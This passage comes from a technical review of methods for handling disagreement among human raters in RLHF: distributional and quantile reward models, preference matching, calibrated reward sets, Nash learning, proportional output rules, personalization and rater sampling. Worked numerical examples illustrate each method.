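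These results come from a small 2023 model that the researchers used only to score existing responses, not to train a language model. The hidden context was a choice between two written standards, and GPT-3.5 supplied half the labels. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect conflicting criteria, which is easier than recovering how satisfaction varies across a population. If the spread in scores came from differences between people, using the 1% quantile would give a very small minority great influence over the score.

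### The Quantile Reward Model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) takes a more direct approach and learns from numerical ratings. Its method, the Quantile Reward Model, uses quantile regression, a standard statistical technique for predicting a chosen quantile instead of an average.

To estimate the quantile at level τ, quantile regression penalizes a guess q for a rating r by

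τ × (r − q) if r is at or above q,

(1 − τ) × (q − r) if r is below q.

For the 20% quantile, the penalty for guessing one point too high is therefore four times the penalty for guessing one point too low. Suppose the ratings are everyone's satisfaction with response x, so 60% are 9, 25% are 2 and 15% are 1. A guess of 1 has an average penalty of 1.01, a guess of 2 has 0.96 and a guess of 3 has 1.16. The best guess is 2, which is x's 20% quantile. At τ = 50%, the best guess is 9. Ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared error, gives 6.05, a score that nobody gives x.

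Dorka applies this to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. A language model with eight billion parameters, already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, converts each prompt and response into features. For each attribute, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles from 5% to 95% from these features. A gating network takes the prompt and outputs attribute weights that add up to 1. The final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level. Dorka trains the gating network on comparisons, using the mean of the final distribution as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss.

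Averaging quantiles can hide a conflict between attributes. Dorka describes the result as a mixture of the attributes' distributions, but it can differ from a real mixture. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A real mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, but the formula gives 0.5 at every quantile, the same as for a response that is certain to score 0.5 on both. Using a low quantile would then not protect against helpful but harmful answers. The final distribution mostly reflects how uncertain the individual attribute scores are.

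The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models choose the better response in each pair. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its features scored 83.6. ArmoRM, which also combines 19 attributes but predicts one score for each, scored 90.8, so most of the gain probably came from the attribute ratings and the gating network rather than the quantiles. The 0.4-point difference is weak evidence for Dorka's suspicion that the quantile method handles conflicting labels better than ArmoRM, and ArmoRM did better on the safety questions (92.2 against 91.1). RewardBench labels one response in each pair as correct, so it can't test whether a predicted spread is accurate.

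Dorka then trained two language models, one on the average predicted reward and one on the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted scores r, with λ > 0. The second objective is risk-averse, meaning it penalizes low scores more heavily. It ranks single responses in the same order as the exponential mean used by Park and colleagues, with α = −λ, but averages over predicted scores instead of people. By the end of training, the risk-averse model's responses had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25%, while the two models' average rewards were similar. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the test doesn't show whether people would find fewer responses unacceptable.

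### Whether the spread represents a population

The Quantile Reward Model's distribution doesn't represent any definable group of people. Language models, not people, supplied the ratings for 13 of its 19 attributes, including those from its largest source, UltraFeedback. The method estimates quantiles by comparing responses with similar features, not by collecting several people's ratings of each response, so the spread partly reflects quality differences that the features miss. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting labels to future work.

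Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on labels from several people, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their models could identify responses on which raters disagreed. On HelpSteer2, models that predicted the full distribution of five-point ratings did this better than models that predicted a mean and variance. This is the most direct evidence here that a predicted spread can track real disagreement. However, each pair had only three to five raters, so the labels represent any larger population very roughly.

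*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that resembles a survey. Each person puts a response into one of six categories, which pair three levels of helpfulness with a label of harmless or harmful. The reward model predicts the share of people who choose each category. When new ratings arrive, the method recalculates the shares.

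Its loss depends on how serious a mistake is. Suppose 90% of people call a response helpful and harmless, and 10% call it moderately helpful and harmless. One prediction wrongly puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless", and another puts them in "not helpful, harmful". Standard classification loss treats these errors alike, but Li and colleagues use optimal transport, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Their scoring table gives 0.5 to moderately helpful and harmless responses, −1 to unhelpful and harmless ones, and −3 to unhelpful and harmful ones. The loss is therefore 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 for the first prediction and 0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35 for the second. But the table also gives −1 to helpful and harmful responses, so confusing them with unhelpful and harmless ones adds nothing to the loss.

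The predicted shares describe differences between people, but Li and colleagues collected distributions for 24,000 responses by asking a commercial language model to play different people, not by surveying real ones. They reduced each distribution to its average score before training the policy. A response that 90% of people find ideal and 10% find useless and harmful scores 0.6, the same as one that 20% find ideal and the rest find moderately helpful. The policy training therefore follows the average rule, on a common scale that the researchers chose, and discards the information about who is badly served.

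*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts scores for several attributes with a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a sample from the distribution. The predicted distribution can have several separate peaks, so it can represent groups with opposing preferences. A more flexible model still learns only the distribution in its data, and comparisons leave much of a population's distribution undetermined.

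### What anonymous comparisons leave open

If each anonymous rater makes one comparison, the data can show what share of people prefer each response in every pair, but not how the same person would choose across different pairs. The next table gives two populations with different preferences.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share in the running example | Share in another population |
|---|---|---|
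| x, y, z | 60% | 45% |
| x, z, y | 0% | 15% |
| y, z, x | 25% | 40% |
| z, y, x | 15% | 0% |

In both populations, 60% prefer x to y, 60% prefer x to z and 85% prefer y to z. Anonymous data with one comparison per person therefore can't distinguish them, however much is collected. But y is the last choice of 15% of people in the other population and of nobody in the running example. Group C ranks z first in the running example, while nobody does in the other population, where the 15% who prefer z to y rank x first.

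Asking each rater about two pairs would distinguish the two populations. In the running example, everyone who prefers z to y also prefers y to x, while in the other population everyone who prefers z to y prefers x to y. MaxMin-RLHF relies on having more than one comparison from each rater to find its groups.

Distributional reward models have the same problem. Even a perfect spread of scores for every response doesn't show whether the people who dislike one answer also dislike the next. Showing this requires modeling each person's or group's preferences across responses, such as with a set of reward functions weighted to match the population's preferences.

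Estimating groups without knowing who made each comparison is difficult even in theory. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers didn't fully understand when a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can be recovered from its comparison probabilities, even if those probabilities are known exactly. An and Du cite Chidambaram and co-authors, who argue that comparisons between two responses can be insufficient when groups' preferences differ systematically, and that richer feedback, such as judgments of three responses, may be needed.

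### Repeated raters and the option to abstain

Repeated judgments can also separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, count a preference for response a as +1, a preference for b as −1, and a tie or refusal to choose as 0. They define three quantities for each pair:

- μ is the average answer across the population.
- τ is the variance, across people, of each person's own average answer. It measures lasting disagreement.
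- α is the share of answers that are ties or refusals.

If raters have to choose, and those with no preference pick at random, anonymous answers show only μ. For a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2, but τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. A 50–50 split could mean that nobody has a preference.

A developer can estimate τ by asking raters the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts themselves, equals τ/2. In a 60–40 split, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.20), or 0.56, so more than half the variation is lasting disagreement. If they contradict themselves 48% of the time, τ is 0 and all the variation is inconsistency. To learn α, the developer has to let raters decline to choose.

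The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their underlying views. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make their disagreement look more lasting than it is.

The guarantees also require a lot of data. When τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, the bound for classifying the disagreement on a single pair with 95% confidence is about 15,000 repeated judgments, 61,000 ordinary ones and 960 with the option to abstain. In easier simulated cases, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other kinds were enough for reliable classification. Ordinary datasets have only a few labels for each pair, so a developer would have to combine similar pairs. Nobody has yet tested the method on real raters.

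Response times may provide similar information more cheaply, since people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better for them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's or group's reward from a few example choices. It found that a standard model remained biased, while one that also received response times could adapt to preferences absent from its training data.

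### Graded ratings

A rating on a scale shows how strongly people feel, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, give the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. On a scale with more points, opinions on abortion may cluster at the two ends, while opinions on traffic stay near the middle.

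Anonymous ratings can reveal the distribution of scores for each response, which is enough to calculate its average and any quantile. But they don't show how the same person rates different responses, and people may use the scale differently.

Kagrecha and colleagues tested how well a few people's ratings predict those of a larger group. A language model wrote 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of the other 19 workers' answers. They also converted the answers to a five-point scale and to yes or no.

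A neural network that had learned how each person's answers relate to the group's needed fewer people to match the accuracy of a simple average adjusted toward the typical distribution of answers. It needed 44% fewer on the five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. With binary answers, it needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers.

The network does better because it can use each rater's habits. To estimate how many people would give a score of 3 or lower, the simple average uses only whether each rater's score is 3 or lower. The network can also use how far each score is above or below 3. If a rater is usually harsh, their mildly negative score may indicate that other people approve.

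For a task more like reward modeling, predicting which of two options people would choose, the network needed 36% fewer people with 11-point ratings and 29% fewer with five-point ones. Training the network requires extra ratings, which offset part of this reduction. In an example with 10,000 items, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that a developer who would otherwise collect 20 ratings per item could collect 14, plus 20,000 ratings for training. This cuts the total by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000.

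Those estimates assume that the same people rate every item. In a typical preference dataset, each rater sees only a small part of the data, so the network would have to handle many missing ratings. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, and the 19 people whose answers they predicted are only a rough stand-in for a population.

*When Less Is More* (2025) finds that if the aim is to recover one correct ranking by counting wins, converting graded comparisons to binary ones can improve accuracy, especially when the comparisons are noisy. But this assumes that a single correct ranking exists. When people want different things, a developer needs to know how strong each preference is, and the conversion removes that information.

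### Margins scaled to disagreement

Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose estimating disagreement with a language model and keeping the ordinary reward model. For each pair, they asked Llama-3 70B, another open model from Meta, to choose a response ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They converted the split into a margin:

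margin = |number of votes for one response − 5| / 5.

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The new loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − margin),

where the winner is still the response chosen by the human rater. If the vote was unanimous, a score gap of 1 incurs the same loss as a gap of 0 would in ordinary training. The model therefore learns larger gaps for pairs on which people probably agree.

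Padmakumar and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged their estimates. The correlation between these averages and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the two datasets that the reward model hadn't trained on, but fell slightly on two of the other four.

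The gains are modest, and the test used only 25 pairs from each dataset. The annotators were also guessing what other people would prefer, so the study doesn't compare the predictions with the preferences of an actual population. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences. Ten answers from one model may reflect that model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

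The formula also ignores which response the language model preferred. If all ten votes contradict the human rater's label, the margin is still 1, so training pushes the scores even further toward the human's choice. The label might be a mistake or reflect a minority view, but the method treats the pair as if everyone agreed with the rater.

A margin can make a score's size more informative, but the output is still one number without a spread. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to score differences but doesn't assume this scale measures rater error. It also shows that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when the strength of people's preferences stays the same.

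## Sharing outputs in proportion to opinion

Even if a reward model represents disagreement accurately, a policy trained on it can ignore the minority. If training only maximizes the score, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response to each prompt, however narrow its lead. People who wanted a different response never get it, whichever rule combined the preferences into a score.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse. In their example, 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, so an accurate reward model scores it slightly higher. A model trained only to maximize that score then gives that response every time. The alternative is to give each response roughly as often as people prefer it.

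### What the reference model preserves

The standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps some variety in the output. If the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choices, the best policy satisfies

policy's odds of a over b = reference model's odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

With a weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the output that a modest majority prefers, as in the earlier 60–40 example. At β = 1, the policy's output shares match the raters' preferences exactly, but only if the reference model gives both outputs equally often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a, but the reference model gives b nine times as often as a. The policy then gives a only 14% of the time. If the reference model instead gives a nine times as often as b, the policy gives a 93% of the time. So the penalty preserves the variety in the reference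 model's outputs, which need not resemble the variety of opinion in the population.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one. But comparing two exact texts may exaggerate the imbalance. Any particular long answer is unlikely partly because the same view can be worded in so many ways, and the model's answers may still express that view often.

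### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. Their preference-matching objective is to maximize

average reward + average of −log π(a).

Slightly raising the probability of response a changes this total at the rate r(a) − log π(a) − 1. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every response, so π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)). A score gap of 0.41 between two responses then gives a 60–40 split. The reference model has no influence. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only regularizer whose optimal policy always matches the reward model, apart from extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

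However, the policy matches the reward model, which may differ from the population's preferences. In the example with groups A, B and C, the scores fitted to pooled comparisons were 0.93 for x, 1.01 for y and 0 for z. Preference matching turns these scores into probabilities of 40%, 44% and 16%, although 60% of people rank x first.

The result also depends on how many ways there are to express each view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, but b has ten equally good wordings and a has one. Each wording of b gets two-thirds of a's probability, so b appears 87% of the time.

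Meaningless text is an extreme case of the same problem, because there is so much of it. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, with the plain entropy bonus, it no longer produced readable text. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. To fix this, they apply the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

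With β at 1, this version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama at β = 0.1, the reduction was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Llama's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254 at β = 1, perhaps because each extra token can add to the entropy bonus. The test measures agreement with the reward model, so it doesn't show that the outputs reflect what people want.

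Xiao and colleagues intend matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 10% of raters get a fact wrong, there is no reason for the model to get it wrong 10% of the time.

### A small set of reward functions

Instead of spreading one reward model's preferences over many responses, a developer can train several reward models that disagree with one another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function in a set a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any pair of responses, the set's share for a is the total weight of the functions that score a above b. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share always equals the share of people who prefer a. Its calibration error is

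the average of (set's share − people's share)²,

taken over prompts and over pairs of responses from the original policy.

In the running example, three functions with the rankings of groups A, B and C, weighted 60%, 25% and 15%, are perfectly calibrated. A single function that ranks x, y, z has an error of 0.114. Adding a second function that ranks y, z, x, and weighting the two at 60% and 40%, reduces the error to 0.0075. Together, the two functions get two of the three pairs exactly right, but neither ranks group C's favorite, z, first.

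Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people and responses there are. Opinion polls work for the same reason. If we pick k people at random and use their reward functions with equal weights, the expected squared error on each pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This can't exceed 1/(4k), so some choice of 25 people must have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points.

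In practice, nobody has those people's complete reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is also NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every pairwise share is known. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one reward model at a time. The training data record the fraction of raters who preferred each response, without identifying the raters or their groups. The first model learns to predict these fractions. Each later model trains on the remaining errors, and the method then recalculates all the weights.

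This procedure can get stuck. In the running example, the first function would rank x, y, z and the second would rank z, y, x. With the best weights, 68% and 32%, the error is 0.014. The set gives y a 68% share against z, but the true share is 85%, so the next function is trained toward the difference, 0.17. A function predicts 0.17 by scoring z above y, so the new function repeats the second one's ranking. The procedure never adds group B's ranking to the set, although doing so would reduce the error to zero.

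Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose labels come from other models instead of people. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to get a lower calibration error than any single function that always votes for its higher-scoring response. The improvement leveled off at about six models. When the models ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed substantially, though less for the Reddit summaries.

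The comparison favors the sets because a single function's vote can only be 0% or 100%. If we instead treat a single Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities as shares, its error in the running example is 0.014, the same as that of the two-function set above. The advantage of a set is that each function can train its own policy, so the disagreement can persist under strong optimization.

A developer could then show answers from all the policies, let each user choose one, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set, partly because it takes fewer resources and partly because a separate function for every user could create echo chambers. They also show that removing functions that disagree unusually often with the population need not ruin calibration. This guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. In MultiPref, where an average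 of 63% of raters choose the majority's response, it would still allow these outliers to hold more than half the weight.

Calibration on pairs doesn't determine how often each response is someone's favorite. In the previous section, 15% of people ranked z first in one population and nobody did in the other, yet both populations had the same pairwise shares. One perfectly calibrated set can therefore produce z 15% of the time while another never produces it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people to rank more than two responses or choose the best of several.

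### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A policy can also mix responses because each one would lose a majority vote to some other response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the share of people who would choose each of two responses. Since the preference model doesn't give each response its own score, it can represent a majority cycle.

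Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer, and the policy that produced it wins. The method searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither could win more often by changing alone. Because the game is the same for both sides, a policy at equilibrium wins at least half the time against every rival, counting ties as half a win.

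Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer b to a, 35% prefer a to c and 35% prefer c to b. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and chooses at random. So b beats a by 65% to 35%, while a beats c and c beats b, each by 67.5% to 32.5%.

To find the equilibrium, write A, B and C for the probabilities of the three responses. Each response must break even against the mixture:

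- For a: 0.35 × C = 0.30 × B.
- For b: 0.30 × A = 0.35 × C.
- For c: 0.35 × B = 0.35 × A.

The solution is 35% for a, 35% for b and 30% for c. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons would rank a first, because a has a Borda score of 1.025, compared with 1.000 for c and 0.975 for b. Strong optimization would then always produce a, even though 65% of choices between a and b favor b.

With a fixed list of responses and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that chooses each response with its equilibrium probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows that indifferent raters don't change the result if they choose at random, and recommends randomizing the order in which raters see the two responses.

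Adding copies of an output doesn't distort the lottery either. If a appears ten times in the list, the copies can share its 35% in any way, and every other output still does exactly as well against the mixture as before.

However, extra support can lower a response's probability. Suppose 10% of people in the example were indifferent among all three responses, so that only 20% preferred b to a. The lottery would give a and b 39% each and c 22%. If those 10% came to prefer b to a, b's probability would fall to 35%, because a would become a weaker opponent for c.

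These mixtures appear only when majorities conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a strict Condorcet winner gets all the probability. In the running example, x beats both y and z by 60% to 40%, so the lottery always gives x. Groups B and C then have satisfaction of 2 and 1, both lower than with y, which pooled scores would select. Nash learning's better bound on average satisfaction, described earlier, doesn't protect these groups. Munos and colleagues note that the equilibrium in their cycle changes smoothly as the groups' sizes change. But with only two responses, raising a response's support from 49% to 51% takes it from never appearing to always appearing.

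### Probabilities that follow group size

The most direct way to share outputs is to pick a person at random and give that person's favorite response. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. In the running example, it gives x 60% of the time, y 25% and z 15%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can reproduce these probabilities from pairwise shares alone, since the same shares can come from populations with different first choices. But pairwise shares do limit how many people can rank a response first. Only 15% of people prefer z to y, so at most 15% can rank z first.

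Kim and colleagues use this limit as their rule. Let u(a) be the lowest share that response a gets against any other response. The policy gives a with probability

π(a) = u(a) / (the sum of u over all responses).

In the example, u is 0.60 for x, 0.40 for y and 0.15 for z. These add up to 1.15, so the probabilities are 52%, 35% and 13%. Each response is guaranteed at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of the probability it would have under random dictatorship, and a developer can calculate that figure without knowing anyone's first choice.

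The table compares the methods, with each group's average satisfaction.

| Method | x | y | z | Group A | Group B | Group C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.40 |
| Preference matching | 40% | 44% | 16% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 5.44 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.05 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 25% | 15% | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.58 |
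| Kim and colleagues | 52% | 35% | 13% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 5.56 |

Kim and colleagues judge rules by four axioms, which their rule satisfies:

- If a response rises in people's rankings, its probability must not fall.
- If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy must favor it.
- A response's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
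- A group must not be able to make its favorite certain by misreporting its other preferences, unless it is the whole population.

For group C, the limit on what misreporting can achieve is a probability of 15% for z, up from 13%.

The third axiom conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner. When one exists, Condorcet consistency gives it all the probability, leaving none for anyone else's favorite. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each u(a) by exp(γ × u(a)). At γ = 0 this is the original rule, and at γ = 10 it chooses x 91% of the time in the example.

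The proportional guarantee also weakens as the list of responses grows. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can always give every response more than 2/M of its proportional probability, which is 10% for a list of 20. Adding copies of a response can raise its total probability. If x appears in ten versions that raters can't tell apart, each has a u of 0.50, and x's total probability rises from 52% to 90%. Since a language model can word one opinion in many ways, a developer would have to group responses by meaning before sharing out probability.

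Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Ordinary RLHF and Nash learning chose movies that beat a random one about 78% and 77% of the time, but gave some people's favorites no probability. The proportional rule gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share of probability, but its choices beat a random movie only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

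They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to answer questions about favorite colors. DPO's answers beat the original model's 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the proportional rule. The least-represented color got almost none of its proportional probability with DPO and 9% of it with the proportional rule. A more realistic test used a dataset of 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons. The researchers grouped the simulated raters once by expertise and once by preferred style, and both times the two methods' win rates differed by less than a percentage point. With the expertise groups, the least-represented group got 14% of its proportional probability under the proportional rule and 13% under DPO. With the style groups, it got 50% and 38%.

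### Who receives the minority's answer

In the running example, average satisfaction is 6.05 if the policy always gives x and 5.58 under random dictatorship. Random dictatorship also lowers the chance that a randomly chosen person gets their favorite output, from 60% to 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%.

This happens because the policy has no information about who is asking. It gives z, group C's favorite answer, to 15% of the people in every group, so 85% of the people who receive z aren't in group C. Even group C would be slightly better off if everyone got y, which it rates 2, because its average rating under proportional sharing is 1.7.

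Sharing outputs in proportion to opinion makes more sense when the same audience sees many of them. A collection of stories or images may be better for including several tastes, and a simulated survey should reproduce the spread of opinion. The approach is harder to justify when one person asks for advice and gets a random point of view. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than mirroring the population's views, though they warn that neutral wording can also be biased.

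### Offering several responses

If users can see more than one answer, they can pick for themselves. In the running example, showing both x and y raises average satisfaction to 7.20 if each person uses the one they prefer. Showing all three answers raises it to 7.50 and gives everyone their favorite.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study what this can achieve when there are too many possible responses to show. Their system produces k answers, and a rival produces one. The system succeeds if a randomly chosen person likes at least one of its answers as much as the rival's. The best success rate any method can guarantee is k/(k + 1): 50% with one answer, 75% with three and 90% with nine.

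To reach this rate, Cai and Zheng imagine a game with k + 1 players. Each player produces one answer, and the player whose answer the person likes best wins. If everyone uses the same policy and ties are broken at random, each player wins 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching policies, so a rival wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k answers from the equilibrium policy. Those k answers therefore succeed at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

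The guarantee requires the policy to be able to produce any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of people rank first. In the running example, this includes y once k reaches 4 and z once k reaches 6. The k answers are drawn independently from one policy, which is easier to train than a system that plans a whole list, but they may repeat. Three draws from the 60–25–15 mixture would miss z 61% of the time, whereas a planned list of three could include every response.

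Cai and Zheng prove that drawing more answers from a Nash learning policy can be almost useless. If 51% of people prefer a to b, that policy always gives a, so 49% of people would still prefer b even if they were given a hundred answers. The best policy for giving one answer can therefore be a bad choice for giving several.

Generating and comparing the answers takes time, and the user has to recognize which one is best. Another model could make the choice using information about the user, as Cai and Zheng suggest, and the system would then be personalizing its answers.

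### Personal answers and common answers

If a user's group is known, as in the method by Brodkey and colleagues, a system can give each group its favorite answer without showing anyone several.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that combining raters' preferences produces an "average user" who may not resemble anyone. A few thousand raters supply the preferences for systems that serve billions of people. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a model trained on the combined data will be too direct for the 40%. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor match on all three.

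Gârbacea argues that personalization can help these users without making anyone else worse off, and cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. A system can personalize without a separate model for each person by putting a user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt, or by training small add-on modules, thousands of which can run on one graphics processor.

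The main reply to personalization is that some behavior has to be the same for everyone. Shared standards let people know what to expect and receive equal treatment, and they give regulators something definite to inspect. If a system had billions of personal versions, each could fail in a different way. Personalization also requires intimate data, and a model with data on someone's weaknesses can more easily manipulate them or keep them from encountering other views.

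Gârbacea accepts much of this but proposes limits. Tone, length, format and technical level can follow the user's wishes, while factual accuracy, safety and the protection of other people from harm must stay the same for everyone. Sensitive topics and questions of value fall in between, and personalizing them would need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Gârbacea also notes that a model shared by everyone could reduce the variety of opinion, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

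These limits make sense, but they leave part of the original problem unsolved. The claim that nobody loses holds for matters such as tone, where one person's answer has little effect on anyone else. It doesn't hold for a summary that a whole committee will read, or a rule about which requests a model should refuse because they could harm others. People disagree about those too, and giving each person a different answer would defeat the purpose. Gârbacea says the limits should be set through transparent and contestable deliberation, which still requires combining people's preferences.

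## Who is asked, how often and how truthfully

Every rule for combining preferences relies on answers from a sample of people, so none can protect a group that the sample leaves out. In the example with groups A, B and C, the max-min rule chooses z because group C rates the other two responses so low. If nobody from group C takes part, the lowest scores are 2 for x, 6 for y and 4 for z. The rule then chooses y, which group C rates at 2. Giving group C extra weight wouldn't help, because the sample contains no answers from that group.

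### How many raters it takes

If a developer picks n raters at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up a share s of the population is (1 − s)^n. With five raters per item, a 5% minority is absent 77% of the time. The developer needs 59 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one member of that minority, and one person may not be typical of the group.

A preference dataset covers thousands of prompts, so a minority with no raters on one prompt may have some on others. But collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't add groups that the panel lacks. A random panel of 40 people, about the number of contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, has about a two-thirds chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 1% of the population.

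Rules that depend on the least satisfied people need especially large samples. The standard error of an estimated satisfaction quantile, the typical size of its sampling error, is approximately

√(q(1 − q)/n) / f,

where f is the density of people at that quantile, meaning the share of the population per point on the satisfaction scale. For low quantiles, q(1 − q) is small, which helps, but f is usually much smaller because few people have scores that low. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer wants a standard error of 0.2.

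| Quantity to estimate | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| Average | 100 |
| Median | 157 |
| 10% quantile | 292 |
| 5% quantile | 447 |
| 1% quantile | 1,394 |

The formula assumes that scores are spread smoothly. When people fall into distinct groups, the estimate jumps, as y's 20% quantile does when group C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. This happens in 17% of samples of 20 raters and about 7% of samples of 100.

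A developer can reduce these errors by recruiting a set number of people from each group and then weighting their answers by the groups' true sizes. This only works for groups the developer can name and reach.

### What changes when different people rate

PRISM is a public dataset for studying how much it matters who gives feedback. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held up to six conversations, a third of them about their values and a third about something controversial. For each opening message, they saw answers from up to four of 21 language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Every rating has a code identifying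 the rater, so researchers can follow one person's preferences across prompts, which anonymous comparisons don't allow.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among Americans, and mistral-7b, a small open model, rose seven places among participants in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain some of these regional differences.

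Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose a model. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. The researchers also drew groups of 100 that were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. The all-white groups chose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for people who weren't white. This is probably because a more uniform group gives less noisy results, and the population average mostly reflects the white majority.

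No choice of panel could have satisfied everybody. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. PRISM's sample includes only English speakers and skews white, Western and educated.

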